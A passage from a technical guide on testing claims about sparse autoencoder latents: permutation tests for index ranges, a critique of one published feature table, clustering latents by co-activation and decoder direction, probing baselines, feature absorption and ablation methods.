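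The search in each shuffle has to cover every pattern that the original search could have reported. If someone looked for regex, word and number ranges and reported the most striking one, each shuffle should look for all three. But people don't usually record what they would have accepted. Someone who browsed features on Neuronpedia can't say how many patterns they considered and dropped, so no shuffle can reproduce their search.

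Testing the range on fresh labels avoids the problem. For their confidence intervals on groups of latents, Suvorikova and colleagues similarly require the analyst to choose the index sets before the evaluation or on independent data. For a range claim, one could use latents with even indices to find the edges of the range, then label those with odd indices to test it. A real concentration would appear in both halves, while a chance cluster among the even indices would not make one among the odd indices more likely. The drawback is that half of the labels are used to find the range.

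### Repeating the test with another seed

The test on the second SAE should use the range written down for the first, without adjustment. The labellers should also start again from activation examples.

It may seem easier to match the latents of the two SAEs as Gerasimov and colleagues do, and give each latent its partner's label. They count two latents from different runs as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They look up each latent's nearest counterpart instead of requiring one-to-one pairs, and found that this barely changed which latents matched.

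But this would leave out every latent without a match, and unmatched latents differ in content from matched ones. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the explanations of latents, and it distinguished those that almost always recur from those that almost never do with 88% accuracy. Most latents in the Llama 3 8B SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared had no match, so a regex group could lose most of its members before the test.

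Matching is better suited to the question of whether positions carry over at all, whatever the labels are. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent's activation energy (its average squared activation, as a share of the total) among its counterparts in another SAE. For a range I in one SAE and a range J in the other, the fraction of energy that goes from I to J is

θ = P(I × J) / a(I)

where a(I) is the energy of range I and P(I × J) is the part of it assigned to latents in J. If the two orders are unrelated, the fraction going from one block of 1,024 to the same block in the second SAE should average 1/24. A much higher fraction would mean that something fixes positions in both SAEs.

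If a block has 300 regex latents in one SAE and about 20 in the other, chance still doesn't plausibly explain the 300. More likely, somebody reordered one of the files. If both SAEs have the concentration in the same place, they probably share a cause, which could be the training loss, the starting weights or a script the developers ran on both.

### Sandoval's feature table

Sandoval's table of labels for latents F00 to F19 is a useful real case because it seems to show a perfect split between two kinds of content. Sandoval studied why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misjudges whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. The model was wrong in all 1,000 trials in a question-and-answer format and right in all 1,000 in a simpler format. To compare the formats, Sandoval used SAEs from *Llama Scope* by He, Shu and colleagues (2024), who had trained them on the base version of the model. At layer 10, 16 of the top 20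 latents were the same in both formats. Sandoval argues that the error comes from these shared latents firing at different strengths.

An appendix lists 20 latents from that layer. Ten "numerical" ones come first, as F00 to F09, and ten "format" ones follow, as F10 to F19. The F-numbers are only row numbers. The actual indices are in the next column, and the two groups look like this once sorted:

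| Group | Indices |
|---|---|
| Numerical | 6012, 8234, 9823, 10049, 11664, 15604, 15789, 19847, 22156, 27391 |
| Format | 7823, 11813, 13492, 14782, 15508, 18967, 20139, 22441, 25523, 31205 |

No range has been proposed here, so we can just test whether one group tends to have lower indices. We rank all 20 latents from 1 for the lowest index to 20 for the highest, and add up the ranks of the 10 numerical ones. The sum is 91. Under random labels it would average 10 × 21/2 = 105, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 10 × 21/12), or about 13.2. This gives z = (91 − 105)/13.2 = −1.06 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.3. Equivalently, the numerical latent has the lower index in 64 of the 100 pairs of one numerical and one format latent, compared with 50 expected by chance.

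A rank sum can miss a range in the middle of the list. If the numerical latents held ranks 6 to 15, with format latents on both sides, their ranks would add up to 105, exactly the average expected by chance. We can check for such a range by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of one group in the sorted list. A single numerical range would give two or three runs. The list has 12, close to the average of 11 expected by chance.

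If we mistook the row numbers for indices, the rank sum would be 55 and there would be two runs. Only one of the 184,756 possible arrangements puts all ten numerical latents first, so the evidence of concentration would look overwhelming, but it would reflect only how Sandoval sorted the table.

Sandoval doesn't claim that the true indices cluster. The paper does claim that even-numbered attention heads handle numerical comparison and odd-numbered ones don't, but attention heads are a separate part of the model with their own numbering. The test isn't strong evidence against clustering, because it would detect only a strong separation. With ten latents in each group, the numerical latent would need the lower index in at least 77 of the 100 pairs to bring p below 0.05.

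The latents are also hand-picked from those active on one kind of question, so they can't represent number latents in general. Some latents in the numerical group wouldn't belong to the number class under the rules given earlier, including one for comparison operators and another for words such as "bigger" and "larger".

It is also unclear which SAE two of the latents come from. In the main text, Sandoval describes 25523 and 22441 as format latents at layer 10 that fire 1.53 and 1.64 times as strongly in the failing format. In an appendix, Sandoval places the same two indices at layer 13, with ratios of 1.5 and 1.6, and describes them as responsible for numerical processing. But the two layers have separate SAEs, so these should be different latents. It would be a remarkable coincidence if two unrelated pairs had the same indices and almost the same ratios. Similar starting weights might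 explain part of it, but I suspect one of the layer numbers is wrong.

Two of Sandoval's indices belong to quite different latents at other layers. Neuronpedia's *LLAMA3.1-8B · 19-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K · 25523* describes the layer 19 latent at index 25523 as relating to organisations, locations and notable figures, and lists closing brackets as the tokens it promotes most. Sandoval calls index 10049 a "magnitude comparator", but Neuronpedia describes the layer 15 latent at that index as firing on quotation marks and dialogue.

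The disagreement about content also affects the test. If 25523 and 22441 belong with the numerical latents, as in the appendix, that group has 12 members and a rank sum of 126. This equals the expected sum for 12 of 20 latents, so even the slight tendency towards lower indices disappears.

### After a positive result

Suppose a range fixed in advance passes the test, and passes again with a new seed. Before concluding anything about how the model organises content, the researcher should check the training design and whether the features were sorted before release. The earlier checks on the configuration file and the loss should reveal any nested groups or supervised slots.

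Sorting is easier to miss, because it doesn't change the SAE's output. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts the latents of a trained SAE by importance, so that the first G latents give a good reconstruction without the rest. Someone with only the sorted file would find that content varies with index, even though training favoured no order. One way to check for this is to repeat the permutation test, but shuffle labels only among latents of similar importance or firing rate. If the concentration disappears, the range reflects importance or frequency, and it contains regex latents along with many others that are equally rare or weak.

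Sorting latents by similarity could produce ranges that follow content. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* looked for blocks of related latents by first searching for a reordering of the encoder rows that would bring such blocks together. In a plot made after such a reordering, a latent's position on the axis is no longer its index. Anyone who takes a range from a figure should look up several of its latents in the original weight file before testing it.

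If the developers still have a checkpoint from before the release, matching its latents to the released ones by decoder direction would show whether anyone reordered them. If no one did, each latent would match the released latent at the same index.

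## Grouping latents by co-activation and direction

Regex latents with scattered indices can still form a group if they resemble each other in some other way. Researchers usually compare latents by decoder direction, by the text on which they fire, or by their effect on the model's output, none of which depends on the index.

### Three kinds of similarity

The cosine similarity of two decoder directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

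cos(d₁, d₂) = d₁ · d₂ / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

To compare firing, we divide some text into units, which may be tokens, passages or whole documents. Both latents fire on m₁₁ of the units, only the first on m₁₀, only the second on m₀₁, and neither on m₀₀. Jaccard similarity takes the units on which at least one latent fires and gives the share on which both do:

J = m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁)

The phi coefficient also uses the units on which neither fires:

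φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √((m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀))

It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no lists, so it is 0 if the latents fire independently and negative if they fire together less often than they would by chance.

The four latents and ten passages below are invented. Passages 1 to 4 are source code, and the rest are shop pages and history articles.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Passages on which it fires |
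|---|---|---|
| Regex character classes, such as `[a-z]` | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Regex quantifiers, such as `{3}` | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| Prices | (0, 0, 1) | 5, 6, 7 |
| Years | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 |

| Pair | Cosine | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two regex latents | 0.8 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Prices and years | 0.8 | 1/7 = 0.14 | −0.22 |
| Character classes and years | 0 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.41 |

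Grouping the latents by direction gives a regex pair and a number pair, years and prices. Grouping them by co-activation puts the years latent with the regex latents and leaves the prices latent in a group by itself, because three of the source files have a copyright year at the top.

Latents can be compared by how much each one raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Since most of these amounts can be noise, as with the PLOS ONE latents, Bricken and colleagues also multiplied a latent's activation at each position by its effect on the token that actually came next. Latents with correlated results help predict the same tokens. In their one-layer model, latents that fired together also tended to be similar by this measure. In a deeper model, a latent also acts through later layers, so it is safer to change the latent and measure how the output changes.

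### Latents that share a direction but not their firing

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two latents can share a direction and never fire together. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a milder case in an SAE on Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but both fired at only seven of the 366 positions where either did, a Jaccard similarity of 0.019.

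Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the chosen target token in most prompts, and the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The two latents belong in one group by direction and effect, although they rarely fire together.

About a fifth of latent pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions, so this pair is not unusual. Direction is also only a loose guide to meaning. The similarity of two latents' directions had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the similarity of their written explanations.

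### The code and mathematics lobe

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether latents that fire in the same documents also have similar directions. They ran Gemma-2-2B on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public text collection, and used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both activated above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

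They used these counts to compute phi for every pair of latents, then applied spectral clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that similar items end up together. When they chose two groups, which they call lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they chose three, the prose lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe also appeared when they replaced phi with Jaccard or any of three other co-occurrence measures.

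They tested the link with direction in two ways:

- They clustered the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and compared the two groupings. The measure was adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The result was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on the 20% of latents they had held out. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random directions.

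Chance can't explain either result, but the number of standard deviations doesn't measure how well the groupings agree. By a rough calculation, two groupings of 16,000 latents into two equal lobes would reach 954 standard deviations if they agreed on only about 64% of latents, compared with 50% by chance. Latents with similar directions had higher phi values in layer 12, but this pattern was less clear in layer 0.

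These lobes are too coarse to test a claimed split into regex, word and number latents. A 256-token block of code can contain a regex, a version number and an English comment, and latents for all three would count as co-occurring. Li and colleagues named each lobe after the clustering, based on the types of document that activated it most, so the names describe documents rather than the tokens on which the latents fire.

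### Clusters on single tokens

In a LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied co-occurring latents in SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They counted two latents as co-occurring only if both fired on the same token. They computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of latents and linked every pair that co-occurred, then removed the weakest links until no connected cluster had more than 200 latents. This left mostly small clusters and latents with no links.

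One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. Latent 12257 is active in every case, latent 15441 is strongest for "some of", and latent 12649 is strongest for "all of". Latents 15441 and 12649 both fire for "many of" and "almost all of", and their relative strengths vary with the quantity. A labeller who saw only the firing tokens would label all three as word latents for "of", although together they represent something closer to an amount. Their indices span more than 3,000 positions, so no short index range would contain all three.

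A cluster of five latents in GPT-2 small fires on one- or two-character tokens in the random-looking part of social media links. The mix of active latents changes with distance from the start of that part. "URL latents" would be a fair name, but it would leave out the information about position.

Clarke and colleagues selected these examples by looking for interpretable cases among the Gemma clusters with five to seven members. They also found that larger SAEs had smaller clusters, and that a smaller share of latents belonged to one. Artefacts can easily create groups. In the first Gemma results, many latents fired on the special marker that opens each text, so latents with nothing else in common co-occurred strongly, and Clarke and colleagues had to exclude such markers.

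### Feature families

Clusters can also be hierarchical. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts. An embedding represents a whole text as a single vector, so two latents co-occur here if they fire on the same abstract.

They divided each co-occurrence count by how often one of the latents fired and discarded values below 0.1. They then kept the strongest links that formed no loops and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. This produced families of latents, each with a general parent and more specific children. In the smallest astronomy SAE, a parent typically co-occurred with its children about 11 times as often as the children did with each other. In the largest machine learning SAE, the ratio was only 1.2, so the hierarchy was weak.

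Number latents could form a similar family, with a latent for digits as the parent and latents for years and prices as children. Grouping by Jaccard similarity might miss this family. If a digit latent fires on all 100 units where a year latent fires and on 900 others, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1.

As evidence that the families are real, O'Neill and colleagues report that latents in the same family co-occurred 1.8 to 8.4 times as often as latents in different families. Some excess is unavoidable because they built the families from those same co-occurrences. When they weighted co-occurrence by activation strength, the ratio for the smallest machine learning SAE fell to 0.89, so co-activation was slightly weaker within families than between them.

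### 256 clusters of mathematics latents

In *IRDS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used clusters of latents to choose mathematics problems for training language models. Their SAE for Qwen3-4B has 81,920 latents, of which they kept the 42,473 that fired on between 1% and 80% of problems. They described each latent by the other latents it fires with and by the variation in its strength that this co-firing doesn't explain, then used k-means to form 256 clusters of 65 to 520 latents. Applied to ordinary text, the 1% cutoff would probably remove most regex latents before clustering.

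For a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, they found 48,907 active latents and sorted nine examples into three types. This looks rather like a split between numbers, words and format:

| Type | What the latents fire on | Indices |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric variation | Problems that differ only in their numbers, such as "Compute C(5,1)" | 2301, 16072, 27000 |
| Shared meaning | Differently worded problems on one subject, such as fuel economy | 45192, 46942, 62446 |
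| Format | Diagram code, multiple-choice options, arithmetic in words | 992, 7344, 32405 |

The three types come from the researchers' own description of nine latents, not from the clustering. They also don't match the content classes defined earlier. For example, a latent for "Five million times eight million equals" is under format, although spelled-out numbers belong to the number class.

The three latents for shared meaning have the three highest indices among the nine examples, but this is only weak evidence of a range. If indices were random, one of the three types would have the three highest or three lowest indices about once in 15 tries, and any of those patterns might have seemed just as striking. The nine examples also aren't a fair sample of the SAE, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

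### Feature splitting

Groups also change with the size of the SAE. In an SAE with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent that seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, the three base64 latents described earlier (for letters, digits and encoded text) appeared to divide those tokens between them. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

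The split follows real differences in the text. The letter and digit latents promote mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent promotes further digits much less. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokenizer would merge two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another. They identified the third latent after noticing that it activated on a token that decodes to six spaces. Its top examples, unlike those of the other two, contained strings that decode to readable text.

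When a latent splits, the resulting latents can belong to a different class. Nobody would call the single base64 latent a number latent, but a labeller might well give that label to the split latent that prefers digits. The same could happen with word latents. For some tokens, the small SAE had one latent that fired on every instance, while larger SAEs had several that fired in different contexts. The purity and coverage of a number group in one SAE therefore don't carry over to an SAE of another size, even on the same layer of the same model.

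Latents in a small SAE don't always split neatly into children in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues linked latents across SAE sizes by how similarly they activated, and found that latents merge as well as split. O'Neill and colleagues matched each latent in a larger SAE to the one with the closest decoder direction in a smaller SAE. Some matched latents had little in common in meaning or activation. Every latent has a nearest match, so finding one isn't evidence of splitting.

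### Checking a group

Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data contain none, so we need to know how tight the clusters would be by chance. One way to estimate this is to shuffle each latent's firings among the documents, which keeps its firing rate but breaks its correlations with other latents, and then repeat the clustering. Li, Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.43 within their clusters, which is hard to judge without the corresponding figure for shuffled data.

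The shuffle should keep firings within the same type of document. In an invented sample of 100 code passages and 100 prose passages, a regex latent fires on 50 of the code passages and none of the prose, and a year latent fires on 60 of the code passages and 20 of the prose. If they fire together on 30 code passages, phi is 0.24 over the whole sample. Among the code passages alone it is exactly 0, because the year latent fires on 60% of them whether or not the regex latent does. The overall association arises only because both latents fire more often in code. An unrestricted shuffle would destroy that association too, so the pair would wrongly seem to have a connection beyond document type.

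Like labels, co-firing needs checking on new documents. Tens of thousands of latents form hundreds of millions of pairs, so some rare latents will fire together a few times by chance.

The number of clusters can also produce the expected answer, because an analyst who wants a regex cluster can keep raising the number until one appears. It is better to fix the number, or the similarity cutoff, before looking at the clusters' contents, or to report how the group changes over a range of settings.

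The groups may depend on two random seeds, one for k-means and one for SAE training. Rerunning k-means with a different seed shows whether the same latents stay together, which adjusted mutual information can measure. Retraining the SAE with a different seed is a harder test. Many latents have no match across SAE seeds, so one should repeat the clustering on the new SAE and compare which text activates each group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupied much the same region in every run, so the groups may recur more reliably than their members.

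Finally, the cluster's name needs its own test, because people usually choose names after seeing a few members. One test is to compare the name with labels that annotators assigned blind, using activation examples and written rules. Suppose that in the earlier hypothetical SAE, with 48 regex latents among 24,576, a cluster called "regex" has 60 latents, of which 27 have the regex label. A random set of 60 latents would contain about 0.1 regex latents on average, so the concentration is clearly not due to chance. Coverage is 56% (27 of 48), but purity is only 45% (27 of 60).

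## Probing: whether a group carries information about its class

An impure group of latents can still carry a lot of information about its class. The cluster of 60 latents with 27 regex labels might detect nearly every regex, since the other 33 latents could improve detection or at least not hurt it. We can test this by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the group's activations alone whether the text belongs to the class.

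### Training and scoring a probe

The usual probe is logistic regression. If the group has g latents, with activations z₁ to z_g on a token, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁z₁ + … + w_g z_g + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the token is part of a regex. Training fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled tokens, and leaves the SAE and the language model alone. We then score the probe on documents that it didn't see in training.

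The score is usually the AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC used for explanations. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC doesn't require a cutoff for p.

### Sparse probing

A probe with a thousand latents can score well by combining many that each predict the class only weakly. Sparse probing limits the probe to k latents, so with k = 1 a single latent has to detect the class. One way to choose the k latents is to take those whose average activation differs most between the class and other text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does this with k set to 1, 2 and 5.

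This method favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent always has activation 1 on regexes and 0 elsewhere, and another averages 25 on regexes and 20 elsewhere. The second has the larger difference in mean activation, although the first separates the classes perfectly. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, instead train a probe with an L1 penalty on all the latents and keep the k with the largest weights.

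Raising k can reveal that several latents share a class. In a layer-0 SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" (index 7112) and another for tokens starting with a capital "L" (index 7657). They scored probes by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 only if both are perfect. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

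SAEBench applies sparse probing to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Probes on the features of every SAE clearly beat probes on k individual entries of the model's activation, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This baseline is easy to beat because single entries usually mix several properties. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range and did little to distinguish one SAE from another.

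Noise is part of the difficulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. With k = 1 and SAEBench's original five datasets, accuracy averaged 0.722, and two single runs would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. A newer version with 113 datasets needed a difference of only 0.004 and was the most reliable measure Chanin audited. A study of one claimed group has one class and perhaps one test set, so it should repeat the training/test split several times and report the spread in accuracy.

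### What to compare a score with

Suppose someone claims that a range of 1,024 latents, in an SAE with 24,576, is the regex range. A probe on the range gets an AUC of 0.93 on new documents, but interpreting that score requires the other scores in the table. All the scores are invented.

| What the probe sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| Claimed range | 0.93 |
| Matched random groups of 1,024 latents, on average | 0.90 |
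| Ten latents chosen from anywhere in the SAE | 0.97 |
| The model's raw activations | 0.99 |
| A plain list of tokens such as `\d` and `[^` | 0.96 |
| Claimed range, trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 |

The range carries information about regexes, but so does almost any group of a thousand latents. Regexes mostly appear in code, and a random group will include latents for brackets, variable names, indentation and other features of code. If 12 of 99 random groups score 0.93 or more, the p-value for the range is 13/100, using the same formula as for shuffled labels. The random groups need to match the range in firing rate and activation strength as well as size. Otherwise a range could score lower than they do only because many of its latents never fire, or higher because it comes from the early part of a Matryoshka SAE, where latents fire more often.

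The ten latents do better than the whole range, so most of them are probably outside it. If position has nothing to do with content, a range of this size would contain 0.4 of the ten on average. There is therefore no reason to single out the range as the regex group. To support the claimed grouping, the range would have to score well above the random groups and contain most of the best latents. It would also help to train a probe on all the latents outside the range. If that probe does just as well, the information is available elsewhere.

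The ten latents must be chosen using only the training documents. Even then, finding good latents is weaker evidence about the SAE than it appears. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. With the best five latents, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower.

The raw activations give a rough ceiling because the latents are computed from them, so scoring below it doesn't refute the claimed group. The token list is a bigger problem for the claim that the group represents regexes, because in this example the list scores 0.03 higher than the range without using context.

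With shuffled labels, the probe should score about 0.5. If it doesn't, something has probably leaked between the training and test sets. But ordinary shuffling doesn't reveal whether the probe has memorised tokens. If "1954" and "2008" appear in both sets, the probe can learn each one separately without using any general information about numbers.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this in 2019. They gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For example, a number probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control would have a selectivity of only 7 points, which suggests that memorising could account for much of its success. Another check is to keep some numerals out of the training set and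 test the probe on them.

### Harder test sets

Numbers and regexes are unusually easy for a probe to detect. The regex `\d` finds every numeral written in digits, and a model's activation on a token normally carries a lot of information about which token it is, especially in early layers. A probe that separates digits from ordinary words with an AUC of 0.99 therefore shows very little. Regexes are almost as easy to tell from news articles, because strings such as `[^` are rare in news articles.

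A harder test removes these clues.

| Class | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "12 days" against "long days" | "twelve days" against "several days", after training only on digits |
| Regex | `^\d{3}$` against a news article | `a.b` in `re.sub("a.b", "", s)` against `a.b` in `s.replace("a.b", "")` |

In the last pair, both lines are Python and contain the string `a.b`. The first uses it as a regex, in which the dot matches any character, and the second searches for those three characters literally. A token list gets an AUC of 0.5 on the tokens of `a.b`, because they are the same in both lines. A probe might still succeed by using `re.sub` earlier in the line as a cue, so the test set should also include regexes in forms the probe wasn't trained on, such as `/a.b/` in JavaScript. The near misses used for labelling also make good negatives, as do date formats such as `%Y-%m-%d`.

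Shortcuts like these occur in real datasets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe used only the last token, and in that dataset the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space.

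Another latent, whose automatic explanation was about strings of numbers, identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. That doesn't make it an Obama latent, and a latent for square brackets could easily be mislabeled as a regex latent in the same way.

A latent can also fail when the language changes. In a test for sentences containing "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase. A latent whose explanation was about computer systems and engineering scored 0.92 in English and 0.45 in French, slightly worse than guessing. A number group could fail in the same way if all its examples were digits, and testing it on "seven" or "sept" would show this.

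### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran the evaluation of 113 classification tasks mentioned at the start, in which latents did no better than raw activations. The tasks range from grammar and news topics to whether code is in C, Python or HTML, but none is about regexes. They used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

They compared SAE probes, mostly with 16 or 128 latents, with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. To test whether a practitioner would gain anything by adding SAE probes to the other five, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each task and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test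 score.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they tried four:

- between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- classes of very unequal size
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- test text that differed from the training text, as with the French sentences (eight tasks)

SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these, and often did worse than logistic regression on the changed text.

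The results depended heavily on how the probes combined tokens. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets while the baseline still used only the last token. SAE probes beat the baseline 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. When the baseline could learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. A comparison between a claimed group and raw activations should therefore let both use the same tokens.

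Their strongest evidence for latents came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with bad labels. Three language models voting together disagreed with about a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences one latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. This could be useful for regexes too, since a program that labels them automatically will make mistakes, but the result comes from only one dataset.

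Later results mostly agree with these findings. A new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat existing SAEs on SAEBench's probing test, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Probes on those activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88, so messy language datasets aren't the only cause of the gap.

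Gallifant and colleagues, however, reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat their baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that the two studies needn't conflict, because they use different latents, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens. It also warns against attributing the different results to any one of these.

These results are only weak evidence against a particular group of regex latents. The studies compared latents with raw activations as classifiers, and a real group could still perform worse. The results do mean that someone who only wants to detect regexes should probably train a probe on the raw activations or write a good token list instead of using the SAE.

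### Feature absorption

A correct group may also miss part of its class because of how SAEs are trained. Suppose the model represents "number" and "year" by perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂. Every year is a number, so the activation on a year is f₁ + f₂, and on any other number it is f₁. The obvious SAE has one latent for each direction, and both fire with strength 1 on a year, giving a sparsity penalty of 2.

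The penalty is lower if the year latent's decoder column is f₁ + f₂, which adds both directions at once, and the number latent's encoder row is f₁ − f₂. On a year, the number latent's activation is then 1 − 1 = 0. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is 1 (or about 1.4 if it takes the length of the decoder column into account, which is still less than 2). Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general direction. They prove that it lowers the loss whenever one feature appears only together with another.

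They also trained a small SAE on four artificial features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature appeared only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. Using BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty didn't prevent this absorption, which frees a place for another latent.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words. They gave Gemma-2-2B two or more solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and trained a logistic probe for each letter on the activation at the word itself. For every Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on the model's main activations, they then found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to each probe. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as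 the probes did.

In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510, which responds to words starting with S, had an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the S words in the test prompt, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Ablation confirmed that the model was using latent 1085 to get the first letter of "short".

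Chanin and colleagues measured how often this happens by

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the logistic probe correctly assigns to the letter

A token counts as absorbed only if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and one other latent clearly provides the letter. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, and was more common in SAEs that were larger or had fewer active latents. The true rate is probably higher, since the definition excludes cases where several latents jointly provide the letter or where the main latent fires weakly.

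Absorption in a claimed number group would look like low coverage with good purity. For example, the group might fire on 70% of numbers and almost nothing else, and mostly miss years and familiar strings such as "911". Its label would be right, but the group would be incomplete. To check for this, we can list the numbers that a probe on the raw activations gets right and the group misses, and see which latents fire on them. Latents whose decoder directions have a positive similarity with the probe's direction may have absorbed "number".

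Adding the missing latents to the group would improve its coverage but could reduce its purity. A latent that fires on "911", "ambulance" and "paramedic" would be labelled "none" under the 80% rule, even if it is the only one that supplies the number direction on "911". The missing latents could also be anywhere in the numbering. The latent for "short" and the latent for S are more than 5,000 indices apart, so a range drawn around one would probably leave out the other. Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption, so a group of general latents from one should have fewer such gaps.

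## Ablation: whether the model uses a group for its class

A probe can pick up information that the model itself never uses. In one version of AlignSAE, for example, the right slot usually fired, but changing it hardly affected the model's answers. To find out whether a model relies on a group of supposed regex latents, we can ablate them and see whether the model gets worse at predicting regexes in particular. (Sandoval acknowledges that the labels for F00 to F19 lack this kind of causal validation.)

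### Removing a group's contribution

1. Run the model on some text up to the SAE's layer, and save the activation x at each token.

2. Encode x to get z and decode z to get x̂. Save the error e = x − x̂, the part that the SAE failed to rebuild.

3. Set the group's latents to zero, or to a fixed mean, and decode again.

4. Add e back, put the result in place of x, and run the rest of the model.

5. Record how much the loss rises on tokens in the class and on other tokens.

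The loss, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise of 0.30 nats typically multiplies that probability by e^−0.30, or about 0.74. We ablate the group at every position because the model may use information from the start of a regex to predict the rest.

Since the decoder just adds up columns, the new activation is

x′ = x − Σ (zᵢ − cᵢ) dᵢ

where the sum runs over the latents in the group, dᵢ is a latent's decoder direction, and cᵢ is the value we set it to. Nothing else in x changes. In the toy SAE from the beginning, x was (3, 2, 4) and x̂ was (2.7, 2, 3.6), so e is (0.3, 0, 0.4). With unit 1 at zero, the decoder gives (2.7, 0, 3.6), and adding e gives (3, 0, 4). This differs from x only by unit 1's contribution.

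If we left out e, the SAE's errors would also affect the loss. Suppose that replacing x with x̂, without ablating anything, raises the loss by 0.25 nats on regexes and 0.10 on other text (invented numbers). Even a group with no features would then seem to matter for regexes. This could well happen because an SAE is trained on few regexes and may reconstruct them badly.

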